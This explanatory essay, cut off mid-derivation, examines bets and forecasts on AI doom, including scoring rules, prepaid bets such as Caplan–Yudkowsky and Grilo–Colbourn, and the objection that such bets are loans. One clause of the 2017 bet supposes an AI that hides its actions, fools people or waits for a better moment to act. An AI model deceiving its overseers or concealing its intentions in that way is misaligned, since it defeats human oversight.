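# Bets and forecasts about the long-run outcome of AI as tests of confident predictions

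## What is a bet about the future of AI supposed to test?

Predictions about the long-run outcome of artificial intelligence (AI) vary unusually widely. Some researchers expect doom, meaning that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of control. Others expect that transformative AI, which changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did or more, will bring growth far faster than any on record. Sceptics expect neither. Many of these claims involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Optimists, pessimists and sceptics often speak with great confidence, and their opponents often challenge them to bet. A bet requires both sides to agree on what would count as being right, the deadline, and what the loser pays.

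Challenging people to bet makes some sense, because argument has done little to settle disagreements about AI. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked on video calls; the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worrier 31. Over that time, the worriers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Of the six worriers who lowered their estimate, three attributed the change to the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from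 policymakers and the public.

An earlier tournament had ended the same way. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters did not materially change either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Ideal reasoners weighing the evidence should have converged somewhat. Karger and colleagues find the result less puzzling if people look for confirmation when they are less likely to face embarrassing feedback, and they note that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. The sceptics are also unlikely to face such feedback, since their 0.12% forecast won't be scored before 2100.

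Proponents and critics of AI seem to disagree mostly about questions that facts could settle. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an algorithmic analysis of what both groups said on the Lex Fridman podcast, finds that they differ mainly over causes and predictions, and much less over morals. People who disagree about what will happen can, in principle, bet on it.

### Odds, prices and scores

Each side of a bet puts up a stake, and the odds are the ratio between the stakes. At 4:1 against doom, a pessimist risks $10 to win $40. Ignoring interest and risk, the pessimist breaks even if the probability p of doom satisfies 40p = 10(1 − p), which gives an implied probability of 20%. For odds of n:1 against, the implied probability is 1/(n + 1).

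By this arithmetic, the two median participants of 2023 should have found many bets attractive. The pessimist's probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 4:1 against, and the sceptic's 0.12% to about 832:1 against. At any odds in between, both expect a profit. At 50:1, which implies a probability of about 2%, a pessimist who stakes $10 to win $500 expects to gain 0.20 × $500 − 0.80 × $10 = $92. The sceptic on the other side expects to gain 0.9988 × $10 − 0.0012 × $500 = $9.39.

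Before they bet, the two people need resolution criteria, the written rules that decide who has won. These rules can define words very differently from ordinary speech. In the 2023 project, "existential catastrophe" included extinction, but also a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the human population below one million, for at least a million years. A bet on "catastrophe" under such rules covers only outcomes that meet the written definition.

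A prediction market extends the bet to many people. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs 20 cents, the price implies a probability of roughly 20%. A trader who thinks the probability is 30% expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so they have a reason to buy, and their buying pushes the price up.

Forecasters can also be graded without betting against an opponent. A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they truly believe. Two such rules are the most widely used, and a lower score is better in both as written here. Let p be the forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

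- The Brier score is (p − o)². A 90% forecast that comes true scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the event fails to happen, the same forecast scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.
- The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. The 90% forecast scores −ln(0.9) = 0.105 when it comes true and −ln(0.1) = 2.303 when it fails.

The Brier score is proper, which means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. For a forecaster who believes 90%, stating 90% gives an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, while stating 100% gives 0.10. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, exaggerating from 90% to 100% would lower the expected penalty from 0.18 to 0.10.

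For confident predictions the choice between the two rules matters a good deal:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.908 |

The Brier score penalizes a failed forecast of 99.9% only slightly more than a failed forecast of 99%, while the logarithmic score penalizes it about 50% more. The logarithmic penalty for a failed forecast of 100% is infinite.

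### The case for betting

In the 1920s and 1930s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring belief through betting. On their interpretation, a person's probability for an event is the price at which that person would willingly take either side of a bet on it. Someone who would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 in the event of doom for 20 cents believes in doom to degree 20%. The interpretation also provides a test of consistency. Suppose a person values tickets on "doom by 2100" and "no doom by 2100" at 60 cents each. An opponent can sell that person both for $1.20, and exactly one will pay $1, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever happens. Avoiding such sure losses requires beliefs that obey the laws of probability, but beliefs can do so and still be far from the truth. Ramsey himself thought money measured belief imprecisely,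 because a second thousand dollars matters less than the first and because some people like or dislike gambling.

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) complained that universities reward academics for telling a good story and being popular, and only loosely for being right. He proposed markets, which he called "idea futures", where scientists would stake their reputations by betting on disputed questions. As a precedent, he cited a wager offered around 1651 by chemical physicians, whom the established doctors kept out of the medical schools. The two sides would take 200 or 500 poor patients from hospitals and camps, divide them by lot, each treat half, and count the funerals, with 300 florins deposited on both sides.

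Hanson's main illustration is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, about three decades before geologists accepted it. In an idea-futures market, Wegener could have offered a token bet at 1-4 odds, in effect claiming at least a 20% chance that a panel of geologists would vindicate him a century later. Opponents who called the theory impossible would then have had to bet against him or leave the 20% unchallenged. As evidence came in, the price of his bets would have risen, and he or his children could have sold them without waiting for the verdict.

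The same mechanism could pay for research. Hanson imagines a laboratory that spends $300,000 measuring the neutrino's mass while the market price implies a 4% chance that the mass exceeds a certain threshold. The laboratory finds that the chance is at most 0.1%, quietly bets against a high mass, publishes its result, and sells when the price has dropped to 0.7%, gaining $400,000. If it fails to persuade other traders, it must sell at a loss or hold its bets for the long term.

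Colin Camerer and colleagues have since tested part of Hanson's proposal by running a prediction market on 21 social-science studies before trying to replicate them. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) declared the test a success, since the traders predicted very well which findings would hold up. That verdict applies to questions that researchers can settle by repeating an experiment. Hanson had similarly limited his claim to questions on which enough study eventually makes one answer stand out to almost everyone.

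Alex Tabarrok (2012) summed up the case for betting in the title *A bet is a tax on bullshit*. He was writing about the forecaster Nate Silver, days before the US presidential election, and wanted pundits to have money riding on what they publish. He later explained in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that the tax falls on people who talk nonsense, because they are more likely to lose their bets, and that it also reduces the supply of nonsense, because people who expect to pay think more carefully before they speak.

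Tyler Cowen, who writes the Marginal Revolution blog with Tabarrok, objected that a duty to bet would tax ideas in general. Bryan Caplan, an insistent advocate of such a duty, conceded in the Bet On It post *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the norm burdens people who think out loud, but only those who refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. This reply works better for a careless claim about next year than for a speculative one about 2100, because a critic may have no decisive objection to the speculative claim and the speaker may have no good reason to back down.

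### The wager on metal prices

Most people who propose bets of this kind have in mind the economist Julian Simon's wager with the biologist Paul Ehrlich. A contributor to Econlib (2013) named Simon, Hanson and Caplan as the people who had taught him to back his claims with money. Ehrlich, the author of *The Population Bomb* (1968), expected population growth to exhaust the planet's resources. He had said that if he were a gambler, he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Simon offered to accept that bet or, more practically, to stake $10,000 that the cost of raw materials would not rise in the long run. Ehrlich could choose the materials and any date more than a year away.

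Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), the parties put $200 on each metal, $1,000 in all, and compared inflation-adjusted prices in September 1980 and September 1990. Simon would pay the difference if the basket rose in value, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket fell.

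Reason's *Ronald Bailey Picks Sides in the Wager* describes the arrangement as a futures contract that required Simon to sell Ehrlich the same quantities of metal ten years later at 1980 prices. There were no odds, and the size of the payment depended on how wrong the loser was. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, because prices cannot fall below zero, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

All five metals became cheaper after the inflation adjustment the bet required, though two had not fallen in nominal dollars. Economists still argue over how far luck decided the result. In October 1990 Simon received a cheque from California for $576.07, with no note, as David Kestenbaum of NPR's Planet Money reported. Ehrlich paid but did not change his mind. "The bet doesn't mean anything", he said, as the environmental writer Donella Meadows recorded. He compared Simon to a man who has jumped off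 the Empire State Building and reports, on passing the tenth floor, that all is well so far.

### Sincerity, skill and the picture of the world

Whether Ehrlich was merely a bad loser depends on what the wager was supposed to test. Caplan, at Econlib (2013), defended bets as a very good way to discover what people really think and to work out who is right. The first aim is to test whether a speaker is sincere, while the second might mean testing either whether the speaker forecasts well or whether the speaker's picture of the world is correct.

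Sincerity is the easiest thing to test, and the test is over once the parties have signed. If a speaker claims to be 90% sure of an event but turns down an even-money bet of $100 on it, they pass up an expected gain of $80. Listeners may then doubt that the speaker meant the 90% seriously, although there can be other reasons for declining. Accepting a bet doesn't prove sincerity either. Tabarrok discusses a fellow blogger who had arranged his bets so that he could not lose, which meant they were not evidence of his beliefs. Tabarrok considers such cases unusual, because most bets of this type are hard to offset elsewhere. Ehrlich easily passes this test, since he chose the metals himself and paid in full.

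Forecasting skill can only be judged from many outcomes. Hanson gives the example of Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unorthodox theory of long-term weather cycles. Corbyn placed about 25 bets a month with the bookmaker William Hill, at odds derived from the official British weather service, and won 80% of them over six months. Hanson puts the probability of doing so by chance between one in 200 and one in 10²⁰, depending on how independent the bets were. Independence matters for bets about AI too, because a single surprise in the technology can decide a dozen of them at once. Even if Corbyn's wins were not luck, they do not show that his theory is true, since a forecaster can do well with a wrong theory or against a bookmaker who offers poor odds.

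A picture of the world is the hardest of the three to test by betting. The rival pictures have to imply clearly different probabilities for the outcome, and the terms of a practical bet often don't meet this condition. Our World in Data makes this criticism of the metals wager. Ehrlich and Simon disagreed about long-run scarcity, but they bet on a ten-year period, in which politics and the business cycle can outweigh any trend. Ehrlich's complaint on this point was fair, though it would have been more convincing if he had made it before 1990.

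Claims about AI can cause the same confusion between being sincere, being right in the short term and being right in the long run. A pessimist who sincerely believes in doom could lose every bet about next year's systems to a sceptic and still be right about 2100. The organisers of the 2023 project left open how much to trust a group's forecasts about the end of the century if its forecasts up to 2030 prove accurate.

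### What an ordinary bet takes for granted

Simon and Ehrlich could rely on two conditions that they did not need to write down. Someone could check the result, because metal prices are public, and the winner could collect and use the money. Simon was alive in 1990, Ehrlich was able to pay the $576.07, and money still had value. The chemical physicians of 1651 had been more careful about payment and wanted both stakes deposited in advance.

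Bets on AI's long-run outcome can fail these conditions in different ways. A sceptic who says that AI will never transform the economy can collect on a bet that it won't do so by 2040, but "never" can't be confirmed on any date. An optimist who bets on explosive growth could check the result in the national accounts, but the winnings might hardly matter in a much richer world. A bet on doom fails both conditions. Nobody would be there to confirm an extinction, and nobody could observe a collapse for the million years that the 2023 definition requires. In the bet at 50:1, the pessimist's expected gain of $92 included $100 from a payment due only after the catastrophe. Without that payment, the pessimist would have an expected loss of $8.

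## How can two people bet on the end of the world?

In a prepaid bet, the optimist gives the pessimist money now, and the pessimist repays it with a premium if the world has not ended by a set date. The optimist has to pay first because the pessimist can't collect after the world ends. If it does end, the pessimist will have had extra money to spend before then. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, calls such bets easy, "despite knee-jerk incredulity".

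Two people can convert any ordinary bet on doom into a prepaid one. Take the bet at 50:1, in which the pessimist risked $10 to win $500:

1. The optimist pays the pessimist $500 today.
2. If the world ends before the deadline, neither side owes anything, and the pessimist has gained $500.
3. If the world survives, the pessimist repays $510 and is $10 worse off.

The gains and losses are the same as before, but nobody has to pay or check anything after a catastrophe. Someone only has to confirm that the world still exists, and if it does, there will be people around to do that.

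The conversion costs the optimist the interest on $500 for the whole length of the bet. At a real interest rate of 2% (2% a year after inflation), that is $10 in the first year alone. An optimist who is certain that the world will survive would therefore lose money on these terms if the bet ran for longer than a year. Prepaid bets need a much larger premium than the odds suggest, partly to cover this interest.

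### The bet of 2017

The best-known prepaid bet on AI dates from January 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long warned that AI would destroy humanity, wrote the terms, and Caplan published them after sending him $100 by PayPal. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that does not share human aims has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.

Most of the clauses deal with what "ended" means. If any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", Caplan wins. The bet is therefore narrower than doom defined as a permanent loss of control. If an AI took over for good but kept a few thousand people alive, Yudkowsky would have to pay. One of Caplan's readers, Mark Bahner, pointed out that even a nuclear war started by machines would probably leave survivors, and he thought Caplan was taking easy money.

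If no biological humans remain, Caplan loses only if an AGI outside human control is diverting most of humanity's "cosmic resource endowment", roughly everything that people could one day have used in space, to ends of little human value. He wins if somebody who wanted to destroy the world does so with an AGI that obeys orders. The cause determines who was right about AI, but it makes no difference to the money. Caplan remarked that he would have been happy to bet at the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

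Another clause deals with deception. Yudkowsky worries about AI systems clever enough to hide what they are doing, so the loser could claim that the world had ended without anyone noticing. The two men agreed that, for the purposes of the bet, the world has not ended if everybody still seems to be alive and nobody definitely knows of anything like an AGI having acted. This applies even if people are living in a simulation or an AGI is fooling them. Caplan would also win if a hostile AI existed on the last day of 2029 but was waiting for a better moment to act.

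Under the remaining clauses, Caplan's heirs can collect if he dies, and Yudkowsky's main heir has to pay if that person inherited more than $200 from him. If the American consumer price index disappears or becomes unreliable, the parties will choose another index or ask a third party, to keep the repayment at about twice the original sum in real terms.

In a comment under the announcement, Yudkowsky warned against reading the bet as his forecast. He wanted to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" and his own "amazing bet-losing ability" by having Caplan bet on the world's survival. The terms obliged Caplan to mention this purpose when he announced the bet. Caplan's own tally in April 2016 showed nine wins, no losses and 13 bets pending (Caplan 2016). He reported winning three more bets that November on the American election, including one that Donald Trump would not concede by the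 following Saturday. Yudkowsky had meanwhile lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol and one against Trump becoming president.

Yudkowsky wrote that the idea "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". But he added that when he joked about what to ask for, a world that lasted until 2030 seemed the most he could reasonably request, and that readers might draw conclusions from that. The remark is gloomy but doesn't give a probability. In March 2024, *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), from the forecasting site Metaculus, counted more than 20 public bets by Caplan, still without a loss. Ted Sanders, another commenter in 2017, suspected that Caplan's real skill was finding people willing to make bad bets.

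### The break-even probability

Whether the 2017 terms were bad for a pessimist depends on the probability of doom and the value of having money early. Suppose the pessimist receives $1 now and must repay R dollars after T years if the world survives. Let p be the pessimist's probability of doom within those T years, and let d be the yearly rate at which the pessimist discounts future money. The parties adjust the repayment for inflation, so d is a real rate.

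A dollar now is worth as much to the pessimist as (1 + d)^T dollars at the deadline. The expected repayment is (1 − p)R, since the pessimist pays only if the world survives. The pessimist therefore expects to gain if

(1 + d)^T > (1 − p)R,

which rearranges to

p > 1 − (1 + d)^T / R.

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. In the 2017 bet, R is 2 and T is 13. A pessimist who doesn't discount must think the probability of doom by 2030 is above 1 − 1/2, or 50%. At a discount rate of 2%, a dollar grows to $1.29 over 13 years, and the break-even probability falls to about 35%. At 5.5%, it grows to $2.01 and the break-even probability is about zero, so someone who discounts at that rate should accept Caplan's $100 even if they are certain the world will survive.

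Caplan himself described the wager as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", because at 5.5% he could have doubled his $100 on his own. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

Interest matters even more over longer periods. LessWrong's *Bets registry*, a list kept on a forum where Yudkowsky was a leading writer, includes a bet from 2012 in which a member called MixedNuts gave him $100 in return for a possible repayment of $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112. Money doubles in a century at 0.7% a year, and at 2% $100 would grow to $724, so the deal strongly favoured Yudkowsky whatever he believed about the future. Repayment also requires much more than human survival. Most people must not have uploaded their minds to computers, and disease, old age, work and natural birth must all still exist. A cure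 for ageing could therefore win Yudkowsky the bet, as could a catastrophe.

The rule can also help two people choose their terms. The most a pessimist should agree to repay, as a multiple of the money received, is R = (1 + d)^T / (1 − p). In a 13-year bet at a discount rate of 2%, a pessimist who puts the chance of doom within that time at 20% should agree to repay at most $162 for each $100, while a sceptic who puts it at 0.12% needs at least $130. Both expect to profit from any repayment in between. This pessimist could refuse to repay $200, the amount demanded in 2017, and still sincerely believe the 20% forecast.

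This holds only if the pessimist has no cheaper way to get money now. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank on better terms would be better off doing that, and critics object that prepaid bets are just loans.

### Greg Colbourn's bets

The largest sum in these bets came from Vasco Grilo, who had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety but had since come to prefer animal welfare. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year over the next decade. Greg Colbourn, an investor, thought AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom.

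Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must pay Grilo, or an organisation Grilo chooses, €20,000 plus American inflation since April 2024. The payment is due in January 2028. If Grilo has died by then, the money goes to the organisation he last named, which at the time was The Humane League, an animal charity. The repayment condition doesn't mention AI, so the parties don't have to agree on what would have caused an extinction.

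Here R is again 2, but T is only 3.67 years. At a discount rate of 5%, a euro grows to €1.20, and the break-even probability is about 40%. Colbourn's own probability was close to break-even. Grilo understood his median date for extinction to be slightly after January 2028, which implies a slightly less than 50% chance of extinction before the deadline. At 48%, for instance, Colbourn would expect to repay €10,400. This is €400 more than he received, but about €1,600 less than the €10,000 would be worth to him by the deadline at a 5% discount rate.

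Colbourn had reasons to discount much more steeply than that. He wrote that a sum given to PauseAI now was worth far more than twice that sum in 2028. Taken literally, this puts (1 + d)^T above 2 and his break-even probability below zero, so he should have accepted the bet even if he expected everyone to survive. He also wanted to draw attention to the risk. The terms of his bet are therefore weak evidence of how likely he thought doom was, and his explicit statements are more informative.

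Colbourn has since made further deals. *Legal template for conditional gift deed* (bruce, 2025) describes one in which the forum member bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US in return for two inflation-adjusted payments from Colbourn, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028. Each payment is due only if more than one billion biological humans are alive then. A catastrophe that killed nine people in ten would release Colbourn from this agreement, but it would not win Yudkowsky the 2017 bet.

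Because Colbourn's payments were split into two instalments, his break-even probability of doom depended on when it was likely to come. Without discounting, it was 33% if all the danger fell before July 2026, since doom would then have cancelled both payments. If all the danger fell between the two payment dates, it rose to 57%, because he would certainly have to make the first payment.

In 2026 Colbourn also accepted a bet with Caplan. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn owes him an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The condition is the same as in Caplan's 2017 bet. Caplan considers the new bet a much better deal because he would double his money in less than four years instead of 13. He argues that pessimists should like it better too, since AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected. A pessimist now has more reason to expect doom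 in any given year, but the new bet covers fewer years.

The table compares the four bets that double the original payment. Its last column gives the real interest rate at which the break-even probability reaches zero.

| Bet | Years | Break-even, d = 0 | Break-even, d = 2% | Break-even, d = 5% | Rate at which it reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and MixedNuts, 2012 | 100 | 50% | below zero | below zero | 0.7% |
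| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 | 50% | 35% | 6% | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.67 | 50% | 46% | 40% | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | just under 4 | 50% | 46% | about 40% | at least 19% |

A reasonable change in the discount rate moves the threshold by about ten percentage points for the two short bets, but from about 50% to almost zero for the 2017 bet.

### Whether the pessimist will pay

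The optimist's worry is counterparty risk, the chance that the loser will not or cannot pay. The optimist hands over the money on the first day in return for a promise from someone who expects the world to end before payment is due.

In his published calculation, Grilo assumed he could otherwise have earned 5% a year after inflation in global shares, which would turn €1 into €1.20 over the 3.67 years. Full repayment would give him €2 for each €1, so he needed to receive at least 1.20/2, or 60%, of what Colbourn would owe. He expected to receive 90%, based on what he knew about Colbourn and information Colbourn had shared with him.

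He put his expected gain at €8,000, the difference between 90% of €20,000 and the €10,000 he had paid. This leaves out the return on shares that he had used to justify the bet. With that return, his €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000, so the expected gain is closer to €6,000. If he expects 90% of the repayment whenever the world survives, the bet has a positive expected gain as long as he puts the chance of doom before 2028 below about 34%. His own estimate was one in ten million a year, and winning will do little to confirm it because the bet would have looked good to him even if he had been far less confident.

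The optimist has less room for error over 13 years. To break even, Caplan needs to expect 65% of the repayment from Yudkowsky if he discounts at 2%, and 94% if he discounts at 5%. Sanders thought the value of the 2017 bet depended most on whether both men or their estates would remember it and bother to settle. Another commenter, Sam, added that Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor was probably connected to his views on AI. A pessimist who became more convinced of doom as the deadline approached would have less reason to keep money aside for repayment.

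One reader raised the same objection with Grilo, arguing that somebody who expects the world to end within four years has little reason to protect their reputation afterwards, and might do better to spend everything on preventing the catastrophe. Colbourn replied that destroying shared trust for short-term gain was the attitude that had created the danger from AI. Grilo was confident for a different reason. He expected the world at the end of 2027 to look about as risky as it did in 2024, in which case Colbourn would be no more desperate than before and would pay.

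The pessimist cannot easily give the optimist security for repayment without losing the benefit of the bet. If Colbourn locked up €20,000 with a third party in order to receive €10,000, he would have less money to use before the catastrophe than if he had not bet. Pledging property he would not have sold anyway would avoid this problem, and he considered offering a house, but he had heard that a court would probably not enforce such a contract. An automatic cryptocurrency contract would require him to deposit much more than he owed, in case prices fell. He preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums at stake. bruce wrote his agreement as a deed for a conditional gift, with a template that others could copy, but did not claim that it would certainly hold up in court.

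### How soon and how deadly

A bet can fail to settle the main disagreement even if both sides honour it. The probability of doom by a given date is the chance that a sufficiently powerful AI arrives by then multiplied by the chance that it destroys humanity if it arrives. Colbourn puts the second at 90%, so the first must be at least about 45% to reach the break-even probability of 40%. If no AGI has appeared by the end of 2027, he will have to pay, but neither side will know whether the 90% was right.

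In 2008, Yudkowsky made a bet that mostly avoids this problem. A commenter who signs as entirelyuseless wrote under Caplan's announcement that they had paid Yudkowsky $10, and that he would pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created unaligned superintelligent AI and the world was not destroyed. LessWrong's register lists the same bet under the name "Unknown", among those that will be "decided eventually".

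The 2008 bet has no deadline, so Yudkowsky loses nothing on it if superintelligence takes longer than he expected. If superintelligence arrived in 2060 and killed everyone, he would have lost the 2017 bet three decades earlier by being wrong about the date, but he would never owe anything on the 2008 bet. He has to pay that one only if the dangerous machine exists and people survive it, which would count against his view of how deadly it is.

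The separation is incomplete, because he also keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds such a machine. Let q be the chance that somebody does, and h the chance that it then ends the world. Without discounting, Yudkowsky expects to gain if 1,000 × q × (1 − h) is less than 10. If superintelligence is certain to come, h must be above 99%. If q is only 5%, an h above 80% is enough. The parties could have removed q by agreeing that Yudkowsky would return the $10 if no superintelligence had appeared by some date. He would then expect to gain only if h were above 99%, however likely superintelligence was.

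The commenter, Entirelyuseless, was equally sure that any future AI would be unaligned and that the world would survive it, and was mainly uncertain whether superintelligence would come at all. For someone with those beliefs, the bet is profitable if the chance of superintelligence is above 1%.

The two records also differ on a point that could decide the payment. The commenter wrote about "nonaligned" AI, meaning AI whose aims turn out not to match human ones. The original wording in the register requires somebody to design a superintelligence "without paying any attention to Friendliness", Yudkowsky's early term for making AI safe and beneficial. A company that worked hard on safety and failed would meet the commenter's condition but not the original one. If humanity survived that company's machine, the two of them could disagree about whether Yudkowsky owed the $1,000.

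## Is a bet on doom anything more than a loan?

On the day Caplan (2017) announced his bet with Yudkowsky, the economist Scott Sumner objected in the comments that it looked like ordinary borrowing. He asked whether the end of the world would leave him with a mortgage to repay. Critics have since raised the same objection to other prepaid bets. It has four steps:

1. If the world ends, nobody repays a bank loan either.
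2. In case of doom, a pessimist therefore does equally well from a loan and from a prepaid bet. In both cases the money came early and never has to go back.
3. The two deals differ only if the world survives, when the pessimist has to repay the agreed sum.
4. A pessimist who can borrow at a lower rate than the bet charges should therefore borrow, whatever probability they give to doom.

Suppose the pessimist must repay R for each dollar under the bet and L for each dollar under the loan. If the probability of doom before the deadline is p, choosing the loan saves an expected (1 − p)(R − L) per dollar. If L is smaller than R, the loan is therefore the better deal for every p below 100%, and p affects only how much the pessimist saves.

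Colbourn would have saved a lot by taking out a loan instead of betting with Grilo. The bet doubles the repayment over 3.67 years, which is about 21% a year, and also adjusts it for inflation. If inflation averages 3%, Colbourn will owe about €22,300 for the €10,000. A loan at 10% a year would cost him about €14,200, or €8,100 less. Someone who puts doom at 48% would expect to save about €4,200 by borrowing, and someone who puts it at 95% would still expect to save about €400. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, similarly estimated that repaying a four-year loan of 10,000 would take about 15,000. He thought the market for this bet was just the market for four-year personal loans.

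The 2017 bet was cheaper, but a bank loan could have been cheaper still. At 6% a year, a $100 debt grows to $213 in 13 years. Yudkowsky promised $200, adjusted for inflation, which comes to about $276 if prices rise by 2.5% a year. Caplan himself described the deal as mainly a bet on low real interest rates, which is close to Sumner's description.

The idea that a bet on doom amounts to a loan is older than either bet. *Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong post, described a prepaid bet between two people called Alice and Bob. A commenter on the post concluded that people bet on the world's end by taking out loans and against it by issuing them.

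Most personal loans are a poor match for a bet on doom because they require monthly payments from the start. On €10,000 at 10% over 44 months, the borrower pays about €272 a month, and so has repaid about €6,000 halfway through and everything by the deadline. If doom came in the last week, the borrower would avoid almost none of the repayments. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* identifies a closer match, the balloon loan, in which the borrower pays nothing until the end, then repays everything with interest. A bet that pays $100 now for $200 in ten years is equivalent to a balloon loan at about 7.2% a year.

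A lender who receives nothing for ten years loses everything if the borrower defaults. According to iter.ca, this is why most balloon loans are mortgages secured by land, and why fewer banks have offered them since the 2008 financial crisis. The fourth step of the objection therefore works well against a pessimist who owns land, but less well against one who has only a salary, because a bank may not offer that person a loan with the same timing as the bet.

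### Savings and reserves

Many pessimists don't need a lender. Commenting on an Econlib (2012) post about how to bet on the end of the world, a reader called Johnson85 pointed out that a believer could sell everything they own and aim to have nothing left on the last day.

Suppose a pessimist has €20,000 in savings that earn 5% a year after inflation, and wants to spend an extra €10,000 before the end of 2027. They could spend half the savings, and the rest would grow to about €12,000. Or they could accept Grilo's terms, spend his €10,000 and leave their savings alone. The savings would grow to €24,000, but €20,000 of that would go to Grilo, leaving €4,000. The pessimist spends the same amount before the deadline either way, but betting leaves them €8,000 poorer afterwards.

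The bet is even worse for a pessimist who doesn't spend the money. Someone who puts Grilo's €10,000 in a drawer to be sure of repaying it will either die with it unspent or return it with another €10,000. Yudkowsky had made this point to Colbourn in an earlier exchange. Another commenter summarised it by saying that Colbourn had no obvious financial gain if he locked away the money he would have to pay back. Stein-Perlman made the more general point that people look at how much money they have, when what matters is how much they consume.

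Colbourn replied that he planned to keep about half his money for the long term anyway, because he gave the world about a 50% chance of lasting beyond the next five years. He could therefore honour the bet without a special reserve. But the calculation with €20,000 still applies to him, since he could have given PauseAI some of that long-term money instead of borrowing from Grilo.

He had one good financial reason to borrow rather than spend his savings, since he hoped his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, would more than double if the world survived. Suppose two pessimists each have €20,000 invested, and one spends €10,000 from Grilo while the other spends €10,000 of savings. If their investments triple, the first has €40,000 left after repaying Grilo €20,000, and the second has €30,000. At such returns it makes sense to borrow at 21%. But as Stein-Perlman objected,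 the bet then depends on high returns to capital and not really on doom. A cryptocurrency investor who had never heard of AI risk could have accepted Grilo's terms for the same reason.

### Reasons to take the bet anyway

Colbourn's first answer was that banks would not lend to him. He had no stable income, and lenders had already refused him a mortgage on a property he owned because they looked at income rather than assets. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he might lose the coins he had to deposit. The bet with Grilo had the advantage of requiring no deposit. But even at 15%, Colbourn would have had to repay only about €16,700 on a €10,000 loan by January 2028. His answer therefore explains why he couldn't get an ordinary loan, but it doesn't show that Grilo's price was good.

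Colbourn claimed that PauseAI could do far more with a given sum in 2024 than with twice as much in 2028. This claim justifies borrowing at a high rate, but not paying more than necessary, because the campaign could use €10,000 from a bank just as well as €10,000 from Grilo.

Grilo argued that a pessimist should borrow from banks until the next loan would be as expensive as the bet, and then use both. Someone who refuses a beneficial bet because a bank offers better terms, he said, should be asking the bank for more. This is right as long as they still have a good use for another €10,000. The argument also limits the original objection, because banks don't lend unlimited amounts at 10%. Once a pessimist has used up the cheap loans, their views on doom can decide whether they accept a more expensive deal.

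A bet also attracts attention, unlike a bank loan. Sumner said a wager could be worthwhile as a way for two prominent intellectuals to put their predictions on record, but he thought that without the publicity it was just a loan. Colbourn agreed that publicity was his main motive.

### Should pessimists borrow and spend?

Caplan used the loan objection against the pessimists. When he announced his 2026 bet with Colbourn, he remarked that he had never met a pessimist who claimed to be "massively borrowing in order to maximally enjoy their final years". He argued that they obviously would borrow this way if they took their own view seriously.

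Whether this follows depends on p and on how badly the pessimist would live after losing. Suppose someone earns $50,000 a year after inflation and can borrow for four years, at the end of which doom either comes or doesn't. If it doesn't, the borrower repays the debt from the same salary over the next four years. Suppose also that each doubling of yearly spending adds equally to the borrower's well-being, so that a thousand dollars matters much more to someone living on $5,000 than on $80,000.

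Let y be the salary, b the amount borrowed each year and F the total repayment per dollar. The borrower should stop when the last dollar adds as much well-being before the deadline as its repayment is expected to cost afterwards:

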